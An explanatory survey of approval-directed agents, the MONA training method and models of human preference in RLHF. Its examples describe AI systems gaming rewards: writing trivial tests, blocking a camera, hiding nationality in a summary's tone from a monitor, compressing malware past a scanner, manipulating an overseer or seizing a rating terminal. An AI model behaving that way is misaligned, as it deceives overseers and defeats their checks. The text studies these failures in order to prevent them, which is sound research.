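### Doing what the overseer would approve of

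Paul Christiano's *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This resembles his U′, but the judge is an ordinary person with, say, a few hours to think. On Arbital, Christiano prefers a few hours to a very long reflection because thinking for too long might change what the person cares about.

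He says that the weaker of the two, agent or overseer, limits the quality of the decisions. Suppose a chess program calculates that sacrificing its queen wins, but predicts that its overseer would call the move a blunder even after hours of study. The program plays a different move. It also does so when the overseer would recognize a brilliant move but the program can't predict that she would.

Christiano thinks this limit is less severe than it sounds. The overseer rarely has to actually rate anything, so the agent can predict what she would conclude if she had powerful computers, many assistants and plenty of time. She can also judge much smaller choices, such as which lines of play the program examines. An AI that made billions of small decisions a second, each as carefully as she would, could be much smarter than she is.

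Christiano calls this agent *act-based*, along with *imitation learners*, which do what the user would tell them to do, and *narrow value learners*, which do what the user would prefer them to do. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains the idea with the game-playing program AlphaZero. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win, and its short-term preference is the move its network suggests immediately. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a long search.

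Christiano writes on Arbital that all these agents "only have as much foresight as the user". He thinks the user can be somewhat slower than the AI, and might take days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. He also admits that it isn't clear what makes a preference narrow. A chess player can have preferences about a move, keeping a bishop, winning, and living a fulfilling life. Even a narrow preference, such as approving of castling, depends on the moves she expects afterward.

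Christiano hopes that act-based agents will tolerate mistakes. An apathetic overseer would get a lazy agent rather than a hostile one, and even a poor model of people should predict that they don't approve of being killed. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky objected that an AI might learn that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, get "utility" slightly wrong, and kill its users because doing so would maximize its mistaken version. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, and that an AI should be able to notice that.

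Ryan Carey's objection is harder to answer. He accepts that small errors may do little harm if an AI chooses the kinds of actions people usually take. But an AI that searches for the highest-rated action may find a strange one that it rates highly only by mistake.

### A bridge that may collapse

Even a knowledgeable overseer can mislead the AI by rating actions in the wrong way. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether it will. Suppose she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is best if the bridge is sound, so the AI expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking another route. It therefore crosses, risking disaster to save a little time.

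In the oracle experiment, only the order of the ratings mattered, because the AI received them. An AI that has to guess the ratings averages over several possibilities, so the size of the gaps between ratings also matters.

Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks the overseer should probably use both. First, she can judge the action by what the AI knows, and rate crossing highly only if the AI knows that the bridge is safe. This is easier if she understands what the AI is thinking. Second, she can make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. She might rate a safe crossing 1, the other route 0.995 and a collapse 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI now takes the other route. It will do this whenever the penalty for caution is less than 1 percent of the penalty for a collapse.

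### When a forecast of approval makes itself true

In one version of the proposal, the AI learns what approval means from examples instead of being given a definition. At each step, it takes the action for which it expects the highest rating. The overseer can later enter a rating for any action at any step, including actions the AI didn't take, and the AI updates its predictions. A capable AI will eventually learn that "approval" means whatever rating the overseer is going to enter. But her rating may depend on what the AI does before she enters it. Christiano notes that the ratings the AI expects therefore depend on its predictions of its own later actions.

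He argues that this agent has less reason to manipulate its overseer than one that maximizes reward. Suppose flattery would raise all the overseer's ratings by 0.2, but she always rates honest work 0.1 higher than flattery. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives flatters her, because it gains 0.2 and loses only 0.1. The approval-directed agent works honestly, because honest work has the higher rating whether or not anyone flatters her.

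This protection fails if an act can reverse the order of the ratings. Suppose the AI can either do nothing or alter the overseer's judgment, perhaps with an argument that converts her to alien values. An unaltered overseer would rate doing nothing 1 and the alteration 0. An altered overseer would rate doing nothing 0 and the alteration 1. Let q be the probability, according to the AI, that it will alter her. The expected ratings are

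Alter: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

Do nothing: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q

The AI alters her judgment only if q is greater than one half.

| AI's forecast that it will alter her (q) | Expected rating of altering | Expected rating of doing nothing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | nothing, as forecast |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | nothing |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | alters her |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | alters her, as forecast |

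So q = 0 and q = 1 are both self-consistent, like the forecasts of A and B in the coordination problem. In that problem, people could see afterward that the other plan would have been better. Here the overseer approves of what happened in either case, because an overseer who has been altered approves of the change.

A program that maximizes the next rating it receives would compare the rating an unaltered overseer gives to doing nothing with the rating an altered overseer gives to altering her. In this example, both ratings are 1. If the altered overseer were slightly more generous, the program would alter her regardless of its forecast. Christiano's agent, by contrast, can behave well consistently, but its procedure doesn't guarantee that it will. When a critic raised a similar case in an online discussion, Christiano answered that lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine how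 it behaves.

An outsider who expects to gain access to the AI could exploit the same circularity by planning to enter fraudulent ratings. If the AI predicts these ratings, they may affect its behavior before anyone enters them. In the worst case, Christiano writes, that change in behavior gives the outsider access.

### Protecting the overseer's judgment

One of Christiano's protections is to define approval as the rating the overseer would give if the AI didn't take the action. The alteration then gets 0 and doing nothing gets 1, whatever q is, which removes the circularity. But this doesn't reverse the effects of earlier actions. A series of small changes, each acceptable to the overseer at the time, could still change her judgment a lot.

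*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes a similar solution, in which the human judges every plan as she is now. A plan to brainwash her gets a low score because she dislikes it now, even if she would like it afterward. The realistic agent protected its goals in the same way, by judging the future with its present utility function. The essay compares this to a man who is proud of his honesty and admires someone who values honesty. He doesn't try to win her approval by tricking her, because he imagines what she would think of the trick.

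The essay also repeats two problems that Abram Demski raised. A person can't inspect the billions of plans that a capable AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for her, and the substitute's judgments may come to differ from hers. She also can't judge a plan that depends on physics she has never heard of. Christiano's program, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is meant to solve such problems by building up overseers and agents together. The essay rejects IDA but offers no complete alternative.

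Christiano's other main protection is to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. A critic replied that what counts as one action depends on the model the AI has learned. For example, the AI might use a single action to disable the terminal where the overseer enters ratings, then take as long as it liked to gain control of the terminal and give that action a perfect rating. Christiano still found a one-step agent much less frightening than one that plans far ahead, but he agreed that learning approval from examples was much weaker than the other versions of his proposal.

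Other critics pointed out that even a simulated overseer can be manipulated, since an AI that tries enough descriptions of actions on her may find one that tricks her into approving. Defenders answered that searching over single small actions gives the AI fewer chances to find such a description, and that the overseer should be smarter than the process that proposes the actions. Christiano would also have the AI make its internal decisions according to what it expects the overseer to approve of, so it would look for a flaw in her judgment only if it expected her to approve of looking. He considers it an open question whether anyone can build a capable AI that has no goals of its own at the level of these internal decisions.

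### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of approval into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it. The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an AI might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught.

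Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards,

where later rewards may be discounted. MONA trains it to maximize

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and A(s, a) is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The researchers split each episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step separately. A high reward at the end therefore never reinforces the earlier action that made it possible.

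Training with MONA avoids the double counting that occurs when a designer uses the evaluator's ratings as ordinary rewards. If a program trained this way were offered the long route worth 4 or the quick result worth 10, it would just compare those two numbers.

An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an ordinary agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over the present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action, but no reason to prepare a trick that would raise its later rewards.

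### Easy tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then code that passed them. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions didn't include checking whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Training used 649 problems, and evaluation used another 500.

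After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. Given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests it had never seen. The results came from ten runs of each method. The base model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left it room to improve but made the experiment less realistic.

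The podcast host Daniel Filan questioned how much of this success was due to MONA. Trivial tests are correct, so a judge that checked only correctness would rate them as highly as thorough ones, and MONA would not train the model to avoid them. David Lindner, one of the researchers, replied that the judging model probably also gave higher ratings to more comprehensive tests, as a person would. MONA therefore needs an overseer who slightly prefers good first steps, even if she can't explain what is wrong with bad ones.

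The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarized an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any reference to it. The model then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the summary. The correct answer agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and with nationality every time. It earned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average score without using nationality was

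0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above this limit, while its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change didn't affect its performance.

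The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its reward, so it rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. The difference between the methods here came mainly from whether the reward for the decision could reinforce the summary, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of an overseer's foresight.

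The third experiment tested foresight directly. An agent on a four-by-four grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both in. The researchers based the approval on the value of each situation to an agent that behaved as intended, and in some runs they added random errors.

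With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera. Larger errors in the approval made the MONA agent less reliable, but at some somewhat longer planning horizon it still did well without cheating. An agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it cheated less than one with very inaccurate approval. MONA also retrained an agent that had initially always blocked the camera.

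The researchers had planned a test with two agents that bid against each other in auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so the test couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

### What the overseer assumes about later steps

An approval is a forecast, so the overseer has to assume something about what will happen after the action. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

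| How the overseer decides | Who takes the later steps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task | the overseer, in imagination | she must be able to plan the whole task |
| She predicts how useful the action will be | the AI, but she doesn't see what it does | the AI learns only strategies that make sense to her |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | whoever the predictor assumes | the predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that the AI will cheat |
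| She finishes the task in a simulator | the overseer | the AI can nudge her into completing a trick |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | the AI | the AI can learn any trick that works in the simulator |
| The AI finishes the task in the real world | the AI | this is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models.

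The evaluator in the oracle experiment had to predict the AI's real continuation as accurately as possible. Accuracy can be harmful when an overseer's measure of success is flawed, because the better she forecasts the reward the AI will actually get, the more her approval rewards the tricks that produce it. In a further loan experiment, a separate model that was no longer being trained made decisions from the summaries, and the score of those decisions served as the approval. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions.

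Approval based on what someone else would do next can still lead to good results. Suppose the overseer correctly calculates what each action would be worth if she took over afterward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent will then earn at least as much measured reward as she would. This is the guarantee for a reference policy μ, where μ is the overseer's own policy. If she instead assumes the best possible continuation, the agent's policy is optimal.

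Real training is imperfect, however, so the overseer can be misled if she judges an action by what she would do next. She might approve of building the powerful tool because she would almost certainly use it well, even though the AI would misuse it half the time.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training can reward long-term deception if the overseer misjudges what the AI's actions will lead to. In his example, which Filan recalled, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves the paragraph because she imagines the finished book selling well, not realizing that it will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that the best policy under MONA could therefore still be bad, but thought training was much less likely to find it.

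Filan concluded that the danger arises when an overseer can foresee the success a trick will bring but not the trick itself. If she doesn't foresee the success, she won't reward the trick's first step, and she won't reward it if she understands how the trick works either. Lindner thought this combination was rare, though he agreed that a prediction market might produce it. Filan suggested another case, in which the AI sets up a company or a program to pursue some target, and the overseer can tell that it will probably reach the target but not how.

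*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines where approval should come from. It reproduces the result that ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera while MONA doesn't, then replaces the exact values with several kinds of learned approval. This is a useful step because no real overseer has exact values, but the setting is still a small grid.

### The price of staying within the overseer's understanding

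MONA usually earns less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't try to maximize the total. In the coding experiment this was an advantage, since the reward was flawed. Where the reward is accurate, as in a game with clear rules, MONA may produce a less capable agent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent that learned from their approval would probably never have played it.

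Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is less damaging than it looks. When Lee returned to the board, he studied the move seriously, and commentators seemed to understand it fairly soon. People can often recognize a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. Lindner made the same point about research proposals, which he finds much easier to evaluate than to write. He expects MONA to allow abilities well beyond those of its overseers.

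The designers can also let the agent optimize over several steps before the approval takes over. This usually, but not always, makes it more capable and more likely to cheat. In one small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that optimizes over one step earns 91, while one that optimizes over two earns −91. They also warn that a short-sighted agent may happen to take the first step of a trick because that step looks good for other reasons. Lindner would make each step as long as possible, provided that within one step the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe or prepare one that people couldn't stop.

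In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most cheating, but they expected this to become harder. Suppose an AI whose task is to make money starts sending malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If the designers use the scanner's alarms in ordinary training, the AI may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the AI has no reason to learn this, because compressing the software wouldn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

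The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes MONA among the methods for dealing with deceptive agents. Lindner told Filan that his team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations, and that nobody trying to build a good coding agent would set up the task as they did. Filan proposed retraining a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgment of each position, to see how far the program could surpass the amateur. He thought a graduate student could plausibly do it, and Lindner said that such programs are no longer that hard to train.

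## What ratings of unfinished behaviour measure

Under MONA, the overseer knows she is making a forecast. People also make forecasts in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the more common way of training an AI from feedback, but nobody asks them to. A person compares two short clips of an AI's behavior, or two pieces of text, and picks the better one. A program then searches for a reward function that would explain many such choices, and the AI learns to maximize that function.

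The clips people compare usually stop partway through a task. Someone who compares two chess openings has to guess how each game would continue, so her choice depends on that guess as well as on the moves she saw. The program receives only her choice, and what it infers about her goals depends on what its designers assume she was judging.

### Three models of a comparison

A *segment* is a stretch of behavior that begins in one state and ends in another. The usual models give each segment a score and assume that a person chooses segment 1 over segment 2 with probability

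1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 4 gives 98 percent. The models differ in how they calculate the score. Let V*(s) be the highest Q* in state s, and let the sums run over the steps of the segment:

Partial return = Σ r(s, a)

Regret = Σ { V*(s) − Q*(s, a) }

Bootstrapped return = Σ r(s, a) + V(end)

Under the *partial return* model, which Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, a segment's score is the reward so far. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed using minus the *regret* instead, where regret measures how far the actions in the segment fall short of the best ones. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward so far plus the reward the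 person expects after the segment ends. This expectation, V, may be wrong.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of partial return with an agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will be indifferent between them. If the agent starts four steps from the goal, the first segment has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and now needs six more. The regret model predicts that 98 percent of people will choose the first segment.

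### A pair that divides the models

In an example by Marklund and Van Roy, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the robot stands in the second of ten cells in a row, loses 1 point for each step, and gains 10 points for reaching the treasure in the tenth cell. Segment A takes one step left and segment B takes two steps right. The row ends in a wall, but the person watching may think it wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would come out on the right.

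| Model | Segment A | Segment B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A |
| Regret, given the actual wall | 2 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, if she knows about the wall | 0 | 2 | B |
| Bootstrapped return, if she thinks the row wraps around | 8 | 4 | A |

Segment B ends six steps from the treasure, so its end is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and its bootstrapped return is −2 + 4 = 2. If the row wrapped around, segment A would end one step from the treasure, and its bootstrapped return would be −1 + 9 = 8.

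When each action has only one possible result, a segment's regret is V*(start) minus its bootstrapped return calculated with V*. So if both segments start in the same state, the two models can disagree only when the person's expectations differ from V*.

Regret and bootstrapped return can also disagree when the starting points differ. Suppose one chess player defends a bad position perfectly, so its value stays at −5, while another weakens a winning position from 10 to 6. Neither has earned any reward yet. The first player has the lower regret, 0 against 4, but the second has the higher bootstrapped return, 6 against −5. Regret measures how well someone played, while bootstrapped return also reflects how good the starting position was.

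The measures also treat luck differently. If someone wins the lottery with a ticket that was a bad bet, partial return and bootstrapped return both include the winnings. Regret compares the expected value of buying the ticket with that of not buying it, so it still counts the purchase as a mistake.

### Which model fits people

Knox and colleagues tested how well partial return and regret predicted 1,812 choices by 50 people. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and then compared pairs of short drives. The regret model predicted their choices somewhat better. It gave the choices they made a typical probability of 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return and 50 percent for a coin toss. The corresponding average negative log probabilities, where lower is better, were 0.57,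 0.62 and 0.69.

That is a modest gain. But among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people still tended to choose the drive that improved the van's position more, which is harder to explain by reward so far. This supports any model in which people look ahead, including bootstrapped return. Unlike many people who rate real AI systems, the participants had practiced the game and knew its rewards.

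Partial return has a further problem, which more data can't solve. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. If we add 2 to every step's reward, each step gives 1, and the agent should avoid the goal forever. Yet the difference in partial return between two segments of equal length stays the same, so people who judge by partial return would make the same choices under either reward. By contrast, Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret would be enough to identify the optimal policies.

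They also point out that the most prominent uses of this method with language models treat each reply as a one-step segment. The partial return is then just the immediate reward, and we can't infer from people's choices how much they care about later rewards.

*SP3O* (2026) reports that most existing work still assumes partial return. It proposes a model between partial return and regret that may require the person judging to know less about the environment. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models.

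### Separating goals from expectations

Using regret to interpret people's choices can mislead a program when those people are wrong about the world. Suppose the person watching the robot thinks the row wraps around and chooses segment A. If the program accounts for the wall and interprets her choice as though she knew about it, it will infer that she wants the robot at the left end. It may then reward the robot for pushing against the wall.

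A program that assumes bootstrapped return can avoid this mistake because it learns two functions from her choices, the reward r and her expectation V. It can learn that she expects good things to follow from the left end without inferring that she likes the left end itself. Two segments that end in the same cell show why this is possible. Her expectation for that cell counts equally in both scores and cancels out, so her choice between them depends only on r.

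Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed that it could pass through the outer walls. The program recovered nearly the same reward function from each person's choices. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards took roughly 15,000 comparisons, after the researchers made the task harder by excluding pairs of segments that ended in the same cell. Comparing only segments with the same ending made learning faster.

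Their analysis also covers programs that assume the wrong model. With unlimited data, the program recovers what people want in these cases:

| How people actually choose | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | yes | no | yes |
| By regret, with true beliefs about the world | yes | yes | yes |
| By regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
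| By bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

In the two regret rows, the program has a correct model of how the world works. Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it doesn't help if people judge by regret and are mistaken about the world.

### A reward that contains a little value

When people look ahead but the program is built on the assumption that they don't, it counts their expectations as reward. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) show how much harm this can do, using an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An AI moves among three states. In the common state, its reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it reaches a halfway state with a small probability ε, and its reward there is −1. From the halfway state it can stay or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

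Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An AI that always moves spends on average 15 steps in the common state, one halfway and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible. The worst it can do is stay in the halfway state and earn −1 per step.

Now suppose that the program learns a mixture of the true reward r and the optimal value V*:

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

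Here r̂ is the learned reward, and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. V* measures how much more the AI will eventually earn by starting in one state rather than another, and we can set it to 0 in the common state. With β = 0.15, the numbers are:

| State | True reward r | Value V* | Learned reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway | −1 | 16.8 | 1.66 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

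The halfway state has a high value because the goal is one step away. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 1.66 per step, while going round the full circuit earns (1.66 + 19.8)/17, or about 1.26 per step. The AI therefore stays halfway forever and gets the worst possible true reward, even though the learned reward is far higher at the goal than at the halfway state.

With these numbers, this happens whenever β exceeds about 0.126. If the goal is worth more and is harder to return to, less conflation is enough. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, the threshold is about 0.002.

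The usual method can completely conflate reward and value. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge by bootstrapped return, with V* as their expectation of what follows. Both steps share the reward of the starting state, so the choice depends only on the value of the state each step leads to. A program that assumes partial return then learns V*, up to a constant, so β is 1. With longer segments, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

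Something similar happened in a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play video games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. People apparently favored clips in which the player climbed the ladder, and the trained program stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the program walked back and forth under a suspect's window instead of catching him.

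*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* adds a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the AI's learned reward function gives credit for each short success, the AI might keep patients at one minute, because a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward. A designer who noticed this could correct it, but the AI might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

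The proofs cover only the three-state example. The paper suggests that the danger is greatest where the AI can't return to the rewarding states often but can easily stay in unrewarding states that people expect to lead to a reward. It also acknowledges that reward functions learned in practice are unlikely to be exact mixtures of r and V*.

Mistaking regret for reward does less harm, at least in theory. In the three-state example, staying halfway has a regret of 1 + 1.12 = 2.12 at every step, while always moving has none, so an AI that treats negative regret as its reward keeps moving. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports that using negative regret as the reward preserves the optimal policies if the program learns it exactly, but that programs that learned only an approximation did poorly in experiments.

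### What raters believe about the AI

All these models leave open whose future behavior the rater imagines. The regret model assumes that she compares each action with the best continuation, as Q* does. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that she uses the continuation she expects from this particular AI. Her score for a segment is then

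Σ { Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s) },

where π is the policy she believes the AI will have after training and Vπ(s) is the value of following π from state s.

In Dandekar and colleagues' example, a car faces the same choice as the program on the cliff grid, between a short road along the edge and a longer, safer one. If the rater prefers the cliff road because she assumes perfect driving, a less capable AI may learn to take it and go over the edge. They argue that the rater should judge by the best policy that training can produce from the available comparisons.

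An experiment tested this on a seven-by-seven grid, using simulated raters and varying how often the AI moved at random. When the AI never moved at random, raters who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while raters who thought half its moves were random produced 3.47. When half its moves were random, raters who knew this produced −7.36, while raters who assumed there were no random moves produced −8.45. But the correct belief wasn't always best. When one move in ten was random, raters who assumed there were no random moves produced 3.11, while raters who knew the true rate produced 1.47.

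A further experiment showed that people's beliefs about an AI can change their ratings. Participants compared clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the AI drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the group that watched nothing, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

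Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters an honest sample of the current AI's behaviour, including its failures. This should make the forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't remove the circularity. A rater who thinks the AI is clumsy will steer it away from the cliff road, and it may then never learn to drive there safely.

### When raters misread what the AI has done

A rater can also be wrong about the behavior she is watching. In a 2017 experiment, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated hand. Some raters watching the video thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded the AI for this.

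Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest crediting such a rating to what the rater believed she saw. They assume that she thinks in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand". Let R(k) be how much she likes feature k, B(o, k) how strongly she believes it is present when she sees o, and F(x, k) how strongly it is present in the actual behavior x. Then

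Her rating of what she sees = Σ over k of B(o, k) × R(k)

True worth of the behavior = Σ over k of F(x, k) × R(k)

If the designers know B, each rating gives them an equation for the unknown values R. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a video in which she believes the hand has grasped the ball, so a grasp is worth 10. She gives 7 to another in which she believes the hand has grasped the ball and scratched the table, so a scratch is worth −3. If the hand only hovers in front of the ball and makes a scratch the camera doesn't show, she would rate this 10, but the designers can work out that by her own values it is worth −3.

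The method fails if no video ever leads her to believe that a scratch occurred, because the designers then can't learn from her ratings how much she minds one. Lang and Forré prove that the designers can recover the value of every possible behavior if they can produce every combination of features that can actually occur by adding and scaling the combinations she would believe in after each video she might see. They don't always need the value of each feature separately. If every grasp came with a scratch, both in fact and in her beliefs, they would only need to know that the pair is worth 7.

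In practice, nobody has a complete list of a person's features. Lang and Forré therefore show that a different model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and meets the same kind of condition. They propose building such a model from a large AI model that already represents many human concepts, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tried this.

These equations can also apply when the hidden part of the behavior comes later. If the rater sees only the beginning, her beliefs about the rest can be features too. Unlike bootstrapped return, this approach allows for a rater who misreads the segment itself. But it needs a model of her beliefs in advance, whereas Marklund and Van Roy's program learns her expectations from her choices.

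### Scoring one step of a solution

Designers of language models face the same problem when a model writes out its reasoning step by step. A mathematical solution may take thirty steps, and often only the final answer is easy to check. An *outcome reward model* scores the finished solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step.

One way to score a step is to have a model complete the solution many times from that point and take the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 succeed, the step scores 0.75. A weaker model might succeed only 4 times from the same point, for a score of 0.25. Both scores can be accurate, because each estimates Qπ for the model that wrote the completions. The scores are also noisy, with a typical error of about 0.125 for 16 completions when the true success rate is one half.

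*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes scoring a step by the change it makes:

Progress = success rate after the step − success rate before it

Scoring each step by its progress, meaning the change it makes to the success rate, gives a model no credit for empty steps. Suppose the success rate starts at 0.4, a good step raises it to 0.6, and a final step completes the solution correctly, raising it to 1. If each step's score were the success rate after it, the total would be 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and a model could raise that to 4.6 by adding five empty steps in the middle. If each step is scored by progress, the total is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 with or without the empty steps, because they don't change the success rate.

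*Rewarding Progress* also argues that the completions should come from a separate model, the *prover*, and not from the model in training. The prover has the role of the reference policy μ that the evaluator could use to rate acts. If the model in training almost never solves a problem, its own completions fail after good and bad steps alike, and a somewhat better prover may be able to tell them apart. But a very strong prover can be as uninformative as a very weak one. Suppose three provers have these success rates:

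| Prover | Before the step | After a good step | After a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Middling | 40% | 65% | 20% |
| Very strong | 98% | 99% | 97% |

In 16 attempts, the weak prover will most likely fail every time and the strong one succeed every time, whether the step before was good or bad. The middling prover will succeed about ten times after the good step and three times after the bad one.

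Ratings based on a strong prover can also mislead the model. If a step sets up an argument that the prover finishes nine times in ten and the model one time in ten, the step will get a high rating even though the model will usually fail to finish the argument. An overseer might make the same mistake by recommending the powerful tool.

The researchers trained programs to predict progress and used them to guide a search for solutions. This search was over 8 percent more accurate than one guided by outcome reward models, and it used computing power 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently.

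According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), developers typically train reward models for reasoning to classify steps as correct or incorrect, and models that write critiques of solutions have become popular. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on people's preferences between pieces of reasoning still commonly treats those preferences as rewards or partial sums of rewards. It proposes using regret instead, because people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining where it is likely to lead.

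Correctness has the advantage that a judge can assess it without assuming anything about who will continue. But a correct step may be useless. Restating the problem is correct but makes no progress, and the trivial tests in the MONA experiment were correct but checked almost nothing. A false step can also leave a strong prover's success rate almost unchanged, because the prover may repair the error.
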